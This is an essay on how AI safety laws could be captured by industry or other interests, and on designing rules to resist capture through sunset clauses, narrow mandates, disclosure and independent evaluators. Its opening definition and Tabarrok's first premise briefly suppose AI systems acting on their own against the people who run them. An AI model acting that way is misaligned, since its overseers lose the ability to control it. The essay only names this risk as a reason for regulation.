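# Designing AI rules to resist capture through sunset clauses, narrow mandates and disclosure

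## Why critics expect AI safety rules to be captured, and how safety advocates answer

An AI safety rule is a law or regulation that requires companies to guard against serious harm from the AI systems they build, such as a criminal using a model to help carry out a cyberattack, or a model acting against the people who run it. Such rules mostly apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, which lawmakers usually identify by the amount of computing power they use in training. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports more than 1,500 AI bills in US state legislatures in one year and attributes much of this activity to worries about safety.

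Many critics of AI safety bills accept that AI may be dangerous but doubt that government will help. They expect regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency comes to serve a private interest, usually the regulated industry, against the public interest that justified it. One response is to write rules meant to resist capture. Such a rule has an expiry date, fixes in statute what the agency may decide, requires companies to disclose what they are doing instead of asking permission, and has outsiders do the checking. How much sense this makes depends on how capture works and how common it is, and people disagree about both.

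Critics and safety advocates disagree less about the principle that a state may restrict people who impose grave risks on others, which even strong sceptics of regulation tend to grant. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator for AI, yet he cites John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* to support the view that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of a technology whose powers are new to the world. But even if an ideal rule is justified, we can infer little from that about the rule a legislature will actually pass. Public choice, a branch of economics that James Buchanan helped found, addresses that question by treating voters, politicians and officials as people who follow their own incentives.

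### How an industry comes to want regulation

The best-known statement of the worry is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which starts from the state's power to coerce, a power no company has. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Cash attracts new firms that take a share of it, so a barrier to entry better protects the industry's gains. Stigler claimed that industries therefore seek regulation, that as a rule they acquire it, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States, had not approved a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that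 served only one.

The AI counterpart is a licensing requirement. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that governments should form an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI systems. On Stigler's account his motive hardly matters, because a company that already has the lawyers and safety staff to get a licence gains when later entrants need one too.

Stigler argues that voters put up with this because learning about a policy costs more than most of them could save by stopping it. By his estimate, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, but each consumer paid only a little, while every refiner stood to lose a great deal if the quotas ended. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) recalls a possible AI example in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. At a 2023 congressional hearing,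 one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Royalties on training data would bring a publisher or record label substantial income, while users of AI models would each pay slightly more and few would find out why.

Rent seeking means trying to win gains of this kind from government instead of earning them through production. An AI company is engaged in production when its engineers make a model cheaper to run, and in rent seeking when its lobbyists work on the legal definition of a "developer" so that the compliance costs fall on other firms. The R Street Institute expects large AI companies to use this tactic.

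*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why campaigns for regulation sound so high-minded, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drink, and bootleggers because they get a day without legal competition. As a government economist reviewing costly regulations, Yandle had expected industry to be on his side, but he found that some industry people were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He later applied the idea to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. There, the Baptist part is a statement, signed by Altman and many others, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The bootlegger part is the head start that a sheltered market would give to the companies that help write its standards. Yandle allows that Altman may be sincere, and the theory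 does not require anyone to be lying. This also makes it hard to test, since any company that supports any rule will seem to fit.

The evidence for Stigler's strong claim is rather thin. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas within a few years of his article, which is odd if those industries controlled their own regulation. Industry also fought the new environmental regulation of the period and often lost. Stigler's main statistical result, that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, may only show that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and fewer people at risk from heavy trucks.

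A milder version of the capture argument holds up better against these objections. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Drug approval costs a small laboratory relatively more than a large one, and many small banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Critics can make the same argument about AI rules without claiming that any company has bought influence over a regulator.

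Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one. Under weak capture, special interests have made the rule worse, but it is still better than no rule. Much of the argument about AI rules is over which degree to expect.

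### The case that AI regulation is itself unsafe

Tabarrok expects something like the strong kind. In an April 2024 post, he addresses people who want government to control AI because they fear it. His post reads roughly as follows.

1. AI is dangerous because people may misuse it and because AI systems may act on their own against human interests.
2. Governments do not maximise social welfare. What a government does is the combined result of thousands of people looking after themselves, under loose constraints.
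3. Those people have little reason to care about human extinction, since nearly all of its cost falls outside their country's borders and after their next election. Public debt and climate change show how they treat such costs.
4. They do have strong reasons to race other states to military AI and to protect small, well-organised groups at home.
5. Safety advocates may win a good law in spite of these incentives, but the same incentives will later turn the law around.
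6. So it is not enough to show that AI companies put the world at risk. Someone must also show that governments can reliably improve the companies' incentives, and Tabarrok sees little reason to think so.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, because without it an advocate could answer that changing official incentives is the whole point of advocacy. Tabarrok supports this step with the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which the American environmental movement won at the height of its influence. He says the act now exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms, and highways but not high-speed rail, so it obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He adds that many AI safety proposals would have government permit models much as it permits construction under this act.

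The act is a good example of a law that turned out badly, but it is not yet an example of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Tabarrok shows who benefits from the act, but not whether oil companies brought this about or whether the country would have been cleaner without it. In his fourth step, he also raises a different worry. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly and still raced each other to build the bomb, and he expects the same with AI. If he is right, rules for private companies won't help much however they are drafted, because the danger comes from the state's own programmes.

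Tabarrok's post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk write. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, replied in the comments that Tabarrok had not engaged with the case he was attacking. Kokotajlo said advocates know that regulation often misfires and that industries capture it, but want it anyway because they think leaving AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work) unregulated would be even worse. He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen with no regulation.

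Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was not satisfied with this. He had seen very little writing by advocates on how capture could make the danger worse, and he distrusted arguments that a terrible policy is worth trying because the alternative is doom. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent may reasonably fear the remedies of someone who puts it at 80 percent. A government strong enough to impose those remedies might turn totalitarian, or might be worse than the companies at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. A commenter called Orpheus16 answered that nearly all the policy people they regularly spoke to had considered such dangers, at least enough to name the easy ones. Ngo replied that he had meant papers, talks or at least blog posts.

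Kokotajlo conceded a good deal in his answer to Ngo. He recalled raising capture many times in their conversations, and thought he had even called it the most likely outcome, to the point of doubting whether his own work was helping. But he had said that regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible, and he compared it to surgery that often goes badly but without which the patient would probably die. He wanted particular rules that he thought would work "if implemented well", rather than more AI regulation in general, and he was very worried about the implementation.

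Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why people who distrust governments for looking no further than the next election should trust firms that look no further than the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that firms can take a longer view than officials. For example, a farmer about to retire will not ruin his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This reply is weak for the harms that matter most. The price of a farm does not reflect damage to the neighbours, and a company's share price cannot fall after a disaster that leaves nobody to trade the shares. Tabarrok conceded that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

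Some of the disagreement was about how much a pause would reduce AI risk, rather than about capture. Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of doom at not much above 10 percent, estimated that a one-year pause in AI development would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive, because roughly 0.7 percent of people die each year and advanced AI might have saved them. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause at the right moment would lower the risk by at least ten points. People whose estimates differ this much will judge the same rule differently even if they agree on how flawed it is. Seth Herd, who disagreed with most of the post, thought Tabarrok might still be right that regulation would make things worse, and asked for an analysis of particular regulations instead of a list of the ways governments are bad.

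The R Street Institute's case against AI safety rules does not depend on any view about extinction risk. It casts safety advocates as "Baptists", who mostly support the rules sincerely, and argues that market competition gives AI companies a motive to act as "bootleggers", who support rules because they profit from them. Prices for generative AI, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Companies facing that much competition may look to the state for relief. They also know more about the technology than the lawmakers who must define its terms, and the firms that would lose most do not exist yet, so they have no lobbyists. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly describes large technology companies using public fears to shield themselves from competition, though it denies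 that this makes all regulation futile.

This shows that companies have the motive and opportunity to bend AI rules, but it does not identify a rule that a company has bent. A rule that covers only frontier developers also exempts small firms, at least when it is new. Ball explains that this exemption may not last because, as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold covers more and more models and eventually reaches companies that cannot afford to comply.

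### Writing the rule against its own capture

At this point, Kokotajlo and his critics are both largely asking what sort of rule would hold up under lobbying. Four features come up repeatedly.

- A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it (a review clause only requires an evaluation, and leaves the law in force if nobody acts).
- A narrow mandate limits an agency to stated harms, stated firms and stated powers.
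- A disclosure duty makes companies publish or report stated information, where prior approval would make them wait for a regulator's permission before they train or release a model.
- Independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or check a developer's safety practice, do work that would otherwise fall to the agency or to the company itself.

Sunset clauses, narrow mandates and disclosure come from different camps. The case for sunset clauses is closest to public choice theory. Yandle observed that groups that worked hard politically to win a regulation will defend it, so reform is rare. An expiry date makes them win that fight again to keep the regulation. Ball also argues, specifically about AI, that the rules that suit the arrival of advanced AI may be quite wrong for what comes after.

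Narrow mandates have support on both sides. Carpenter and Moss quote Donald Baker, a Justice Department official who told senators in 1975 that the problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board was its broad discretion, which regulatory agencies had generally used to favour the firms they oversaw. On the safety side, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, another LessWrong post, warns that officials with wide discretion are more open to informal influence from the industry people they mix with.

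Kokotajlo, a safety advocate, made the disclosure proposal in the LessWrong thread. At a minimum, he wanted companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish the goals and constraints their AIs are supposed to have, and explain why anyone should believe the AIs have them. If the reasons are poor, the world can at least see that the company has no better ones. Ball, the sceptic, also includes public information about models and their risks among the safeguards he wants to encourage.

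Critics and safety advocates agree most about independent evaluators. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want private regulators to compete for AI companies' business under government oversight; Clark co-founded Anthropic, itself a frontier developer. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper from the AI safety literature, suggests that many private regulators would be harder to capture than one public agency, though its model does not include capture. Ball would let developers opt into certification by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has described a system of accredited evaluators under a federal agency. The R Street Institute goes furthest and prefers "private ordering", in which insurers, standards bodies and other private providers make the rules and compete for trust. The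 obvious difficulty, noted in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's paper, is that a private regulator that sells its services to AI companies may help them cheat.

Kokotajlo thought a plain pause on AGI would resist capture better than any more nuanced scheme, and he feared that the then-popular combination of model tests and safety measures would end up exempting the biggest companies. He has a point, since a short rule has fewer clauses to manipulate. But bootleggers did very well out of Yandle's Sunday closing law, which was about as simple as a law can be.

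### Capture that weakens a rule

Stigler described captured regulators that do too much and shut out competitors, but a company can also capture a rule by making it do too little. Moss and Carpenter call this corrosive capture in their 2014 volume, and they think industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably more common than pressure to expand it. OpenAI's head asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but according to *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, the company also lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" class in the EU's AI law, which carries strict legal duties.

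Corrosive capture may be the worse kind for anyone worried about catastrophe. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists safety among the goals that capture could defeat. *Both eyes open* warns that a captured rule may be worse than none, because decision makers believe that someone is handling the problem and fail to act when it matters.

Protecting an AI safety rule against one kind of capture may make another more likely. A narrow mandate keeps an agency from building a licensing system that shelters incumbents, but lobbyists can narrow the mandate until it no longer covers the harm it was meant to prevent. An expiry date forces companies that profit from a rule to fight for it again in public, but companies burdened by the rule may only have to wait for it to lapse.

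## Finding the routes by which an AI rule could be captured

A clause that blocks one kind of capture can make another easier, so a drafter needs to know which kind to expect before choosing any clause. Wei and colleagues made the most direct attempt to identify the likely kinds in American AI policy. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about through some identifiable mechanism. A bad law that no company pushed for is therefore a policy failure but not capture, and heavy lobbying that leaves the public better off isn't capture either. The bad outcome may be in what a rule requires, in how officials enforce it, or in the agency itself, for example if it lacks the money to act.

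### What policy experts saw companies doing

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Nobody came from a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

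| Mechanism | Interviews that named it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby officials, often at private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund the researchers whom policymakers consult, or supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold what they know, or release only flattering examples |
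| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies give to campaigns or do officials favours |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies stall the bodies that write technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can assess |

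Agenda-setting is hard to spot because a company can do it without asking for anything. The former staffer compared debating technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of. A company's voluntary safety policy may have a similar effect, since it gives lawmakers who want a template for regulation one that the industry has already written. Companies also decide what outsiders learn. One expert pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, most of whom work for the dominant companies.

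Industry organisations hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The experts described some lobbying over definitions. In the European Union, companies tried to widen the AI law's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Companies also lobbied to move duties from those that build models to those that use them.

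The experts disagreed about the revolving door, in which officials come from the industry or leave to work for it. Some saw no major problem yet, but others expected one as soon as rules existed, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. Two experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became involved with the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU law that would have exempted the company.

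Most of the experts feared that capture would produce a weak rule or no rule. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and in two of them the expert played it down. One said that AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, a reason that will no longer apply once they do. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Stigler's worry about barriers to entry was therefore marginal in these interviews, and most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured.

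Interviews like these help identify routes to capture, but they are a poor way to rank them. The sample was not random, and the prepared list may have prompted some answers. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, which shows that experts widely notice it, but it may have changed fewer laws than campaign money. Nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI yet, so the experts had little to say about enforcement. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. People who disagree this much about the public interest will also disagree about whether a given rule is captured.

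Wei and colleagues call their remedies preliminary. They want government to have its own technical staff and computing infrastructure, so that it relies less on companies. They also want watchdogs, independent review of rules, and non-industry funding for universities and auditors. Groups outside the industry should be consulted before a bill is drafted, while its framing is still open, and ethics offices should learn enough about AI to police job changes. Disclosure of lobbying might help a little, though most interviewees doubted it would be enough, and many saw no targeted remedy for deference to status.

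These remedies do not include sunset clauses or narrow mandates. Most would make the agency larger and better informed, whereas public-choice critics would give it less to decide. These aims can conflict. Lobbyists have little to gain from an agency with few staff and little discretion, but such an agency may have to rely on a company's own account of what a model can do. Independent evaluators could check that account, although *Regulatory Markets* warns that private regulators only work if governments are willing to regulate them in turn.

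### Counting capture in news reports and public comments

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of mechanisms. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and developed a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over what people know and say about AI. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Influence over what people know and say about AI was the largest group, followed by evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy or copyright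 rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way.

Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their counts don't support that. They say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on any rule. Their list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair rules, and a company can do both without influencing any official. Under the two-part definition, these are at most attempts at capture. The results also depended heavily on which articles they counted. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but 3 percent of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

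Before they discussed their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common in 35. Since even careful readers disagreed this often, a statute could hardly rely on officials to recognise capture when they see it.

Lawbreaking is another route that a drafter might miss. A rule can pass the legislature intact and still fail because companies ignore it and nobody acts. One expert interviewed in 2024 cited racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, and said that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening.

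*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower concern, that companies might swamp an agency with technical material when it invites public comments on a proposed rule. US agencies generally have to invite such comments and consider them. The team gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The team found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This fits the single interview that mentioned information overload. The study offers little evidence about private meetings or the period before an agency publishes anything. On this evidence, a drafter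 should worry more about companies withholding information than about them sending too much.

### Pressure from outside the AI industry

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that established professions outside AI would turn a regulator of AI models against the uses of AI that threaten them. He bases his argument on SB 1047, a California bill then under debate, which would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers. He assumes that within 10 to 20 years AI will clash with the economic interests of groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators feel pressure from such groups, either directly or through politicians.

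Suppose the Division opens with the sole task of preventing catastrophes. If terrorists start using AI to attack water plants, the FBI and the state attorney general will take over much of the work. If nothing that serious happens, the staff will file certificates and need to justify the new agency. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut fees. Public schools lose pupils and then staff. The teachers' unions, which are among the strongest political forces in California, treat this as an emergency. Ball expects large general models to outperform specialised ones, so the models used for teaching are probably the ones the Division oversees.

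Legislators and unions now ask whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks one how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over any of this, but it has the expertise and a budget to protect, so it re-examines the safety certificates. It can easily find fault with them, because the bill asks developers for "reasonable" assurance and experts disagree about best practice. The Division sends a stern letter, then perhaps a subpoena, and the state may sue. Grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider powers. The Division could also extend its reach without legislators, because the bill lets it change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further for a particular use. Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting that threshold low enough to cover almost any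 model used in schools.

The story is hypothetical, and it depends on an agency with too little to do. Real incidents would give the staff less reason to look for other work. But two of its steps depend on the bill's vague standard and movable threshold, and a drafter can change both. The last step is harder to prevent because no statute can stop a later legislature from widening it. Ball repeated the argument in his 2025 paper on private governance and added finance and the media to the list of threatened groups.

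One reader of the Hyperdimensional essay shared Ball's concerns but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if a scandal breaks and no agency exists, politicians will pass a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader and worse than a minimal rule passed now, with all the same bad incentives. This is a fair point, but it assumes that an existing agency would satisfy politicians.

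Ball's story is not capture on the usual definitions, because the teachers' unions are not the regulated industry. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence. A drafter who guards only against AI companies will therefore miss this route, and may also miss the politicians who run the agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer in which political appointees at the US mine safety agency measurably changed how it acted, beyond the industry's influence. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives an example from finance, where US regulators tightened their framework for singling out systemically important institutions in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change.

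### What it takes to prove capture

It is easy to describe how capture might happen, and Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege it often stop there. A plausible route is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove capture. Besides their test of harm, intent and cause, their formal definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires the shift towards the industry to be consistent or repeated, so one favourable decision is not enough.

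Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission could be made useful to the railroads. His letter records only one interested party's prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence for later writers' claim that established broadcasters were to blame for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to expand the broadcast band in 1927. They report that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

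A critic of AI rules could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a legislature raises the computing threshold in a bill and one company no longer has to comply. The company had a motive and it benefited, but to show capture, the critic would still have to establish that the change made the public less safe, find evidence that the company pushed for it, and rule out other reasons, such as a wish to spare universities. A regulator's reliance on the industry's information does not prove capture either. In a theoretical analysis in the same volume, Nolan McCarty shows that regulators in complex fields may seem to favour industry even while they pursue the public interest, because they need what industry knows.

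The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the statute as the measure and asking whether policy has served the industry instead of the law's intent. This is a good reason to write a rule's purpose and the harms it covers into the statute, where later reviewers can compare them with what the agency did. The test does not help if lobbyists distorted the statute itself, because an agency that faithfully applies it will pass. Reviewers should also consider who is complaining. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that losers in a regulatory fight apply the label "capture" differently from winners.

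Repealing an AI rule because of capture requires more evidence than adding a safeguard against capture. Moss and Carpenter express the difference between weak and strong capture in a formula, where B is a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the loss from capture. In the simplest case, capture is weak while B − K − C is above zero, because the rule is still worth having, and strong once C exceeds B − K. Someone who thinks an AI rule prevents a real chance of catastrophe will set B very high and tolerate a lot of capture. But if companies weaken the rule until it does almost nothing, C grows almost as large as B, and the public bears K for almost no benefit. Repeal therefore calls for evidence about all three quantities, whereas a plausible route to capture is reason enough for a drafter to include a safeguard that adds little burden.

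### Matching features to routes

| Route | Feature meant to block it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | A disclosure duty, with independent evaluators to check what companies report | Companies still influence which risks people measure, and evaluators may come to depend on the companies |
| Revolving door | A narrow mandate, so that a former official has fewer decisions to influence, plus limits on later employment | Companies can hire the people who wrote the statute, and strict limits make it harder to recruit experts |
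| Lobbying over definitions | Definitions and thresholds in the statute, with an expiry date that makes the legislature look at them again | Lobbyists turn to the legislature, and each renewal gives them another chance at the wording |
| Pressure from affected professions | A narrow mandate with a closed list of harms and no agency power to extend coverage | The legislature can add to the list or give the task to another agency |
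| Political use of the agency | Disclosure instead of prior approval, so that officials have no permission to withhold, and an expiry date on the agency's powers | An administration can leave the rule unenforced, or enforce it only against companies it dislikes |

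## Writing the mandate: what the statute fixes and what the agency may decide

A narrow mandate takes decisions away from officials before anyone can lobby them. But those decisions then usually fall to a legislature, which companies lobby too, so it isn't obvious that the public gains when Congress rather than an agency sets a numerical limit. The public-choice economist James Buchanan spent much of his career on why people should settle some questions in advance by a rule. His reasons help explain what a statutory limit can and can't do for an AI law.

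### Choosing rules before playing under them

In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) treat politics much like a game. Each player chooses moves, but nobody chooses the result, which depends on everyone's moves. If the players' aims and abilities stay the same, only a change in the rules will change the pattern of results. On this view, a voter who dislikes what an agency does gains little from a new director, who will face the same incentives as the old one.

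Brennan and Buchanan argue that people will fight less over rules than over results, because a rule applies to many cases and lasts a long time, so people can't be sure how it will affect them. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk price supports because he can work out what he would lose. He might still accept a general rule against political interference with any price, because its effect on him is much harder to predict.

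They call this the veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people imagine that they do not know who they are, but Buchanan's version relies on uncertainty that people really have. An Econlib post explains it with his standard example, accident law. People who know a great deal about themselves still do not know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them could agree on who should pay.

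People behind this veil will try to avoid the worst outcomes. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule that picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison. Everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, yet almost everyone would reject the rule. Similarly, a legislator who creates an AI agency doesn't know who will run it in ten years. It could be someone who wants to license every model, or someone on leave from the largest AI company. Neither safety advocates nor sceptics therefore have much reason to give the agency broad powers.

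*Magna Carta Club*, a post on the blog Bet On It, disputes the veil of uncertainty, claiming that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. In Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a reviewer of *The Reason of Rules* grants that uncertainty makes agreement easier but leaves open whether it could ever produce the unanimous agreement that Buchanan requires of a legitimate rule.

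The theory fits an AI statute poorly. Every large developer knows which side of a computing threshold it is on. An ordinary majority can also repeal the statute, so a company only has to predict its position for the few years the rule is likely to last. Brennan and Buchanan say that a balanced-budget rule adopted for a single budget would hardly be a rule at all. On their theory, an expiry date therefore has a drawback, because it leaves companies less uncertain about how the rule will affect them. They also admit that in politics much the same process produces both the rules and the decisions made under them, which blurs the distinction between the two.

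The agency cannot amend its own statute, so the statute binds it much as a constitution binds a legislature. A company that wants different treatment has to get a bill through the legislature, where its opponents can read the wording, instead of winning one official decision at a time. A drafter should therefore ask whether the agency could change the effect of each clause without new legislation.

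### Whether a rule for a few giant companies is general

Buchanan also wanted laws to treat everyone alike. Buchanan and Congleton's *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998) contrasts this "generality" with ordinary politics, which rewards some groups and punishes others. In *Three Amendments* (2005), an essay for Cato Unbound, Buchanan proposed writing the principle into the US Constitution. He recalled wording that the economist Friedrich Hayek had suggested to him in 1978, which would bar Congress from authorising "any discriminatory measures of coercion".

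A law can single out a group and still pass Buchanan's test if the criterion for belonging is general. State pensions may pass because everyone grows old and people can't change their age to qualify. Aid to disabled people is harder to justify because Buchanan thinks people can manipulate the criteria to some extent. He rejects any programme that picks people by ethnicity, location, occupation, industry or activity.

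A rule for frontier AI developers picks companies by industry and activity, so on a plain reading it fails the generality principle, as do safety rules for airlines and nuclear plants. Buchanan might accept that result, since he asks in the same essay how much regulation could exist if all government action had to be general. Anyone who accepts that the state may restrict people who impose grave risks on others needs a weaker version of the principle. Buchanan more or less supplies one when he concedes that there is no hard line and that we must weigh a breach of generality against the general interest involved. Here that interest is preventing a mass-casualty attack, which is about as general an interest as a law can serve.

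His question about criteria is more useful to a drafter. A clause that covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations names no company, and it applies to future entrants as well as current firms. But a computing total, unlike age, can be manipulated. A company can stop training just short of the threshold, or lobby to set the threshold just above its next model. A drafter can test the number by asking whether they would defend it without knowing which companies it covered. An exemption fails this test if its only defence is that it helps a national champion.

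Generality matters most where the law gives covered companies something they want. A duty that falls only on the largest developers is the reverse of the entry barriers Stigler described, so those developers would have little reason to seek it. Ball, however, proposes offering protection from lawsuits in return for certification. If only firms above the threshold could apply, a few incumbents would get a privilege that their smaller rivals could not. A drafter can avoid this by opening certification to any developer that meets the standard.

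Generality works better as a test for drafters to apply than as a constitutional clause for judges to enforce. William Niskanen, then chairman of the Cato Institute, wrote in his *Reply to Buchanan* (2005) that he could not see how to word a generality amendment without continuing political controversy. Alex Kozinski, a federal judge, predicted that such an amendment would lead to a case like *Bush v. Gore*, the lawsuit over the 2000 presidential election, every day of the year.

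### The harms, the powers and the courts

Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, thinks Buchanan moved too quickly from a principle to a text. Words are ambiguous, their meanings shift as technology and society change, and people will push for the reading that suits them. "Arms" in the US Constitution's Second Amendment now covers weapons far deadlier than those its drafters knew. The clause about commerce between the states now supports federal statutes on labour, farming and civil rights.

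Young also compares two guarantees of free speech. Poland's constitution simply requires the state to ensure the freedom to express opinions. Iceland's lists the grounds on which a law may restrict expression, including public order and "health or morals", and requires any restriction to be necessary and in keeping with democratic traditions. The Icelandic list gives officials more room, even though it looks like the tighter limit, because words such as "necessary" and "morals" can be interpreted so broadly.

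A list of harms in an AI statute can fail in the same way if it uses a phrase like "threats to public safety," which excludes almost nothing. "A model's material help in making a biological weapon" leaves much less to argue about. In Ball's story about California schools, a closed list of harms that left out bias and curriculum would have done more than a higher threshold to keep the agency out of education.

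A closed list omits any harm nobody foresaw. One compromise is to let the agency propose an addition, with evidence, and leave the decision to the legislature. This will be slow, perhaps too slow after a new kind of attack.

Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, gives a regulatory economist's advice on how to choose the harms and the powers. He wrote it in 2023 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and drew on the guidance that US presidents have given agencies since the 1980s. It has four steps:

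1. Show that a problem exists, that it is severe or systemic, and what causes it.
2. Define the outcome wanted and choose the data that will measure progress towards it.
3. List a wide range of responses, including doing nothing, relying on existing law and removing old rules.
4. Rank them by costs and benefits, by cost for a given result, or by the risks each one removes and creates.

Broughel wants legislators to follow these steps too. He warns Congress against vague and sweeping AI safety laws that leave the difficult questions to regulators. Under his first step, each harm on a list needs its own evidence. He thinks advocates of strict rules have the strongest case where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that gives people easy methods for producing dangerous pathogens.

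He is less convincing on extinction risk. He sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and compares prevention (regulation) with resilience (relying on markets and the wealth they create). Resilience wins in four scenarios and prevention clearly wins in none, so he makes resilience the default. But this count means little without some idea of how likely each scenario is. In two of the four wins, he assumes no policy could achieve the desired outcome, and in the other two AGI is impossible or harmless.

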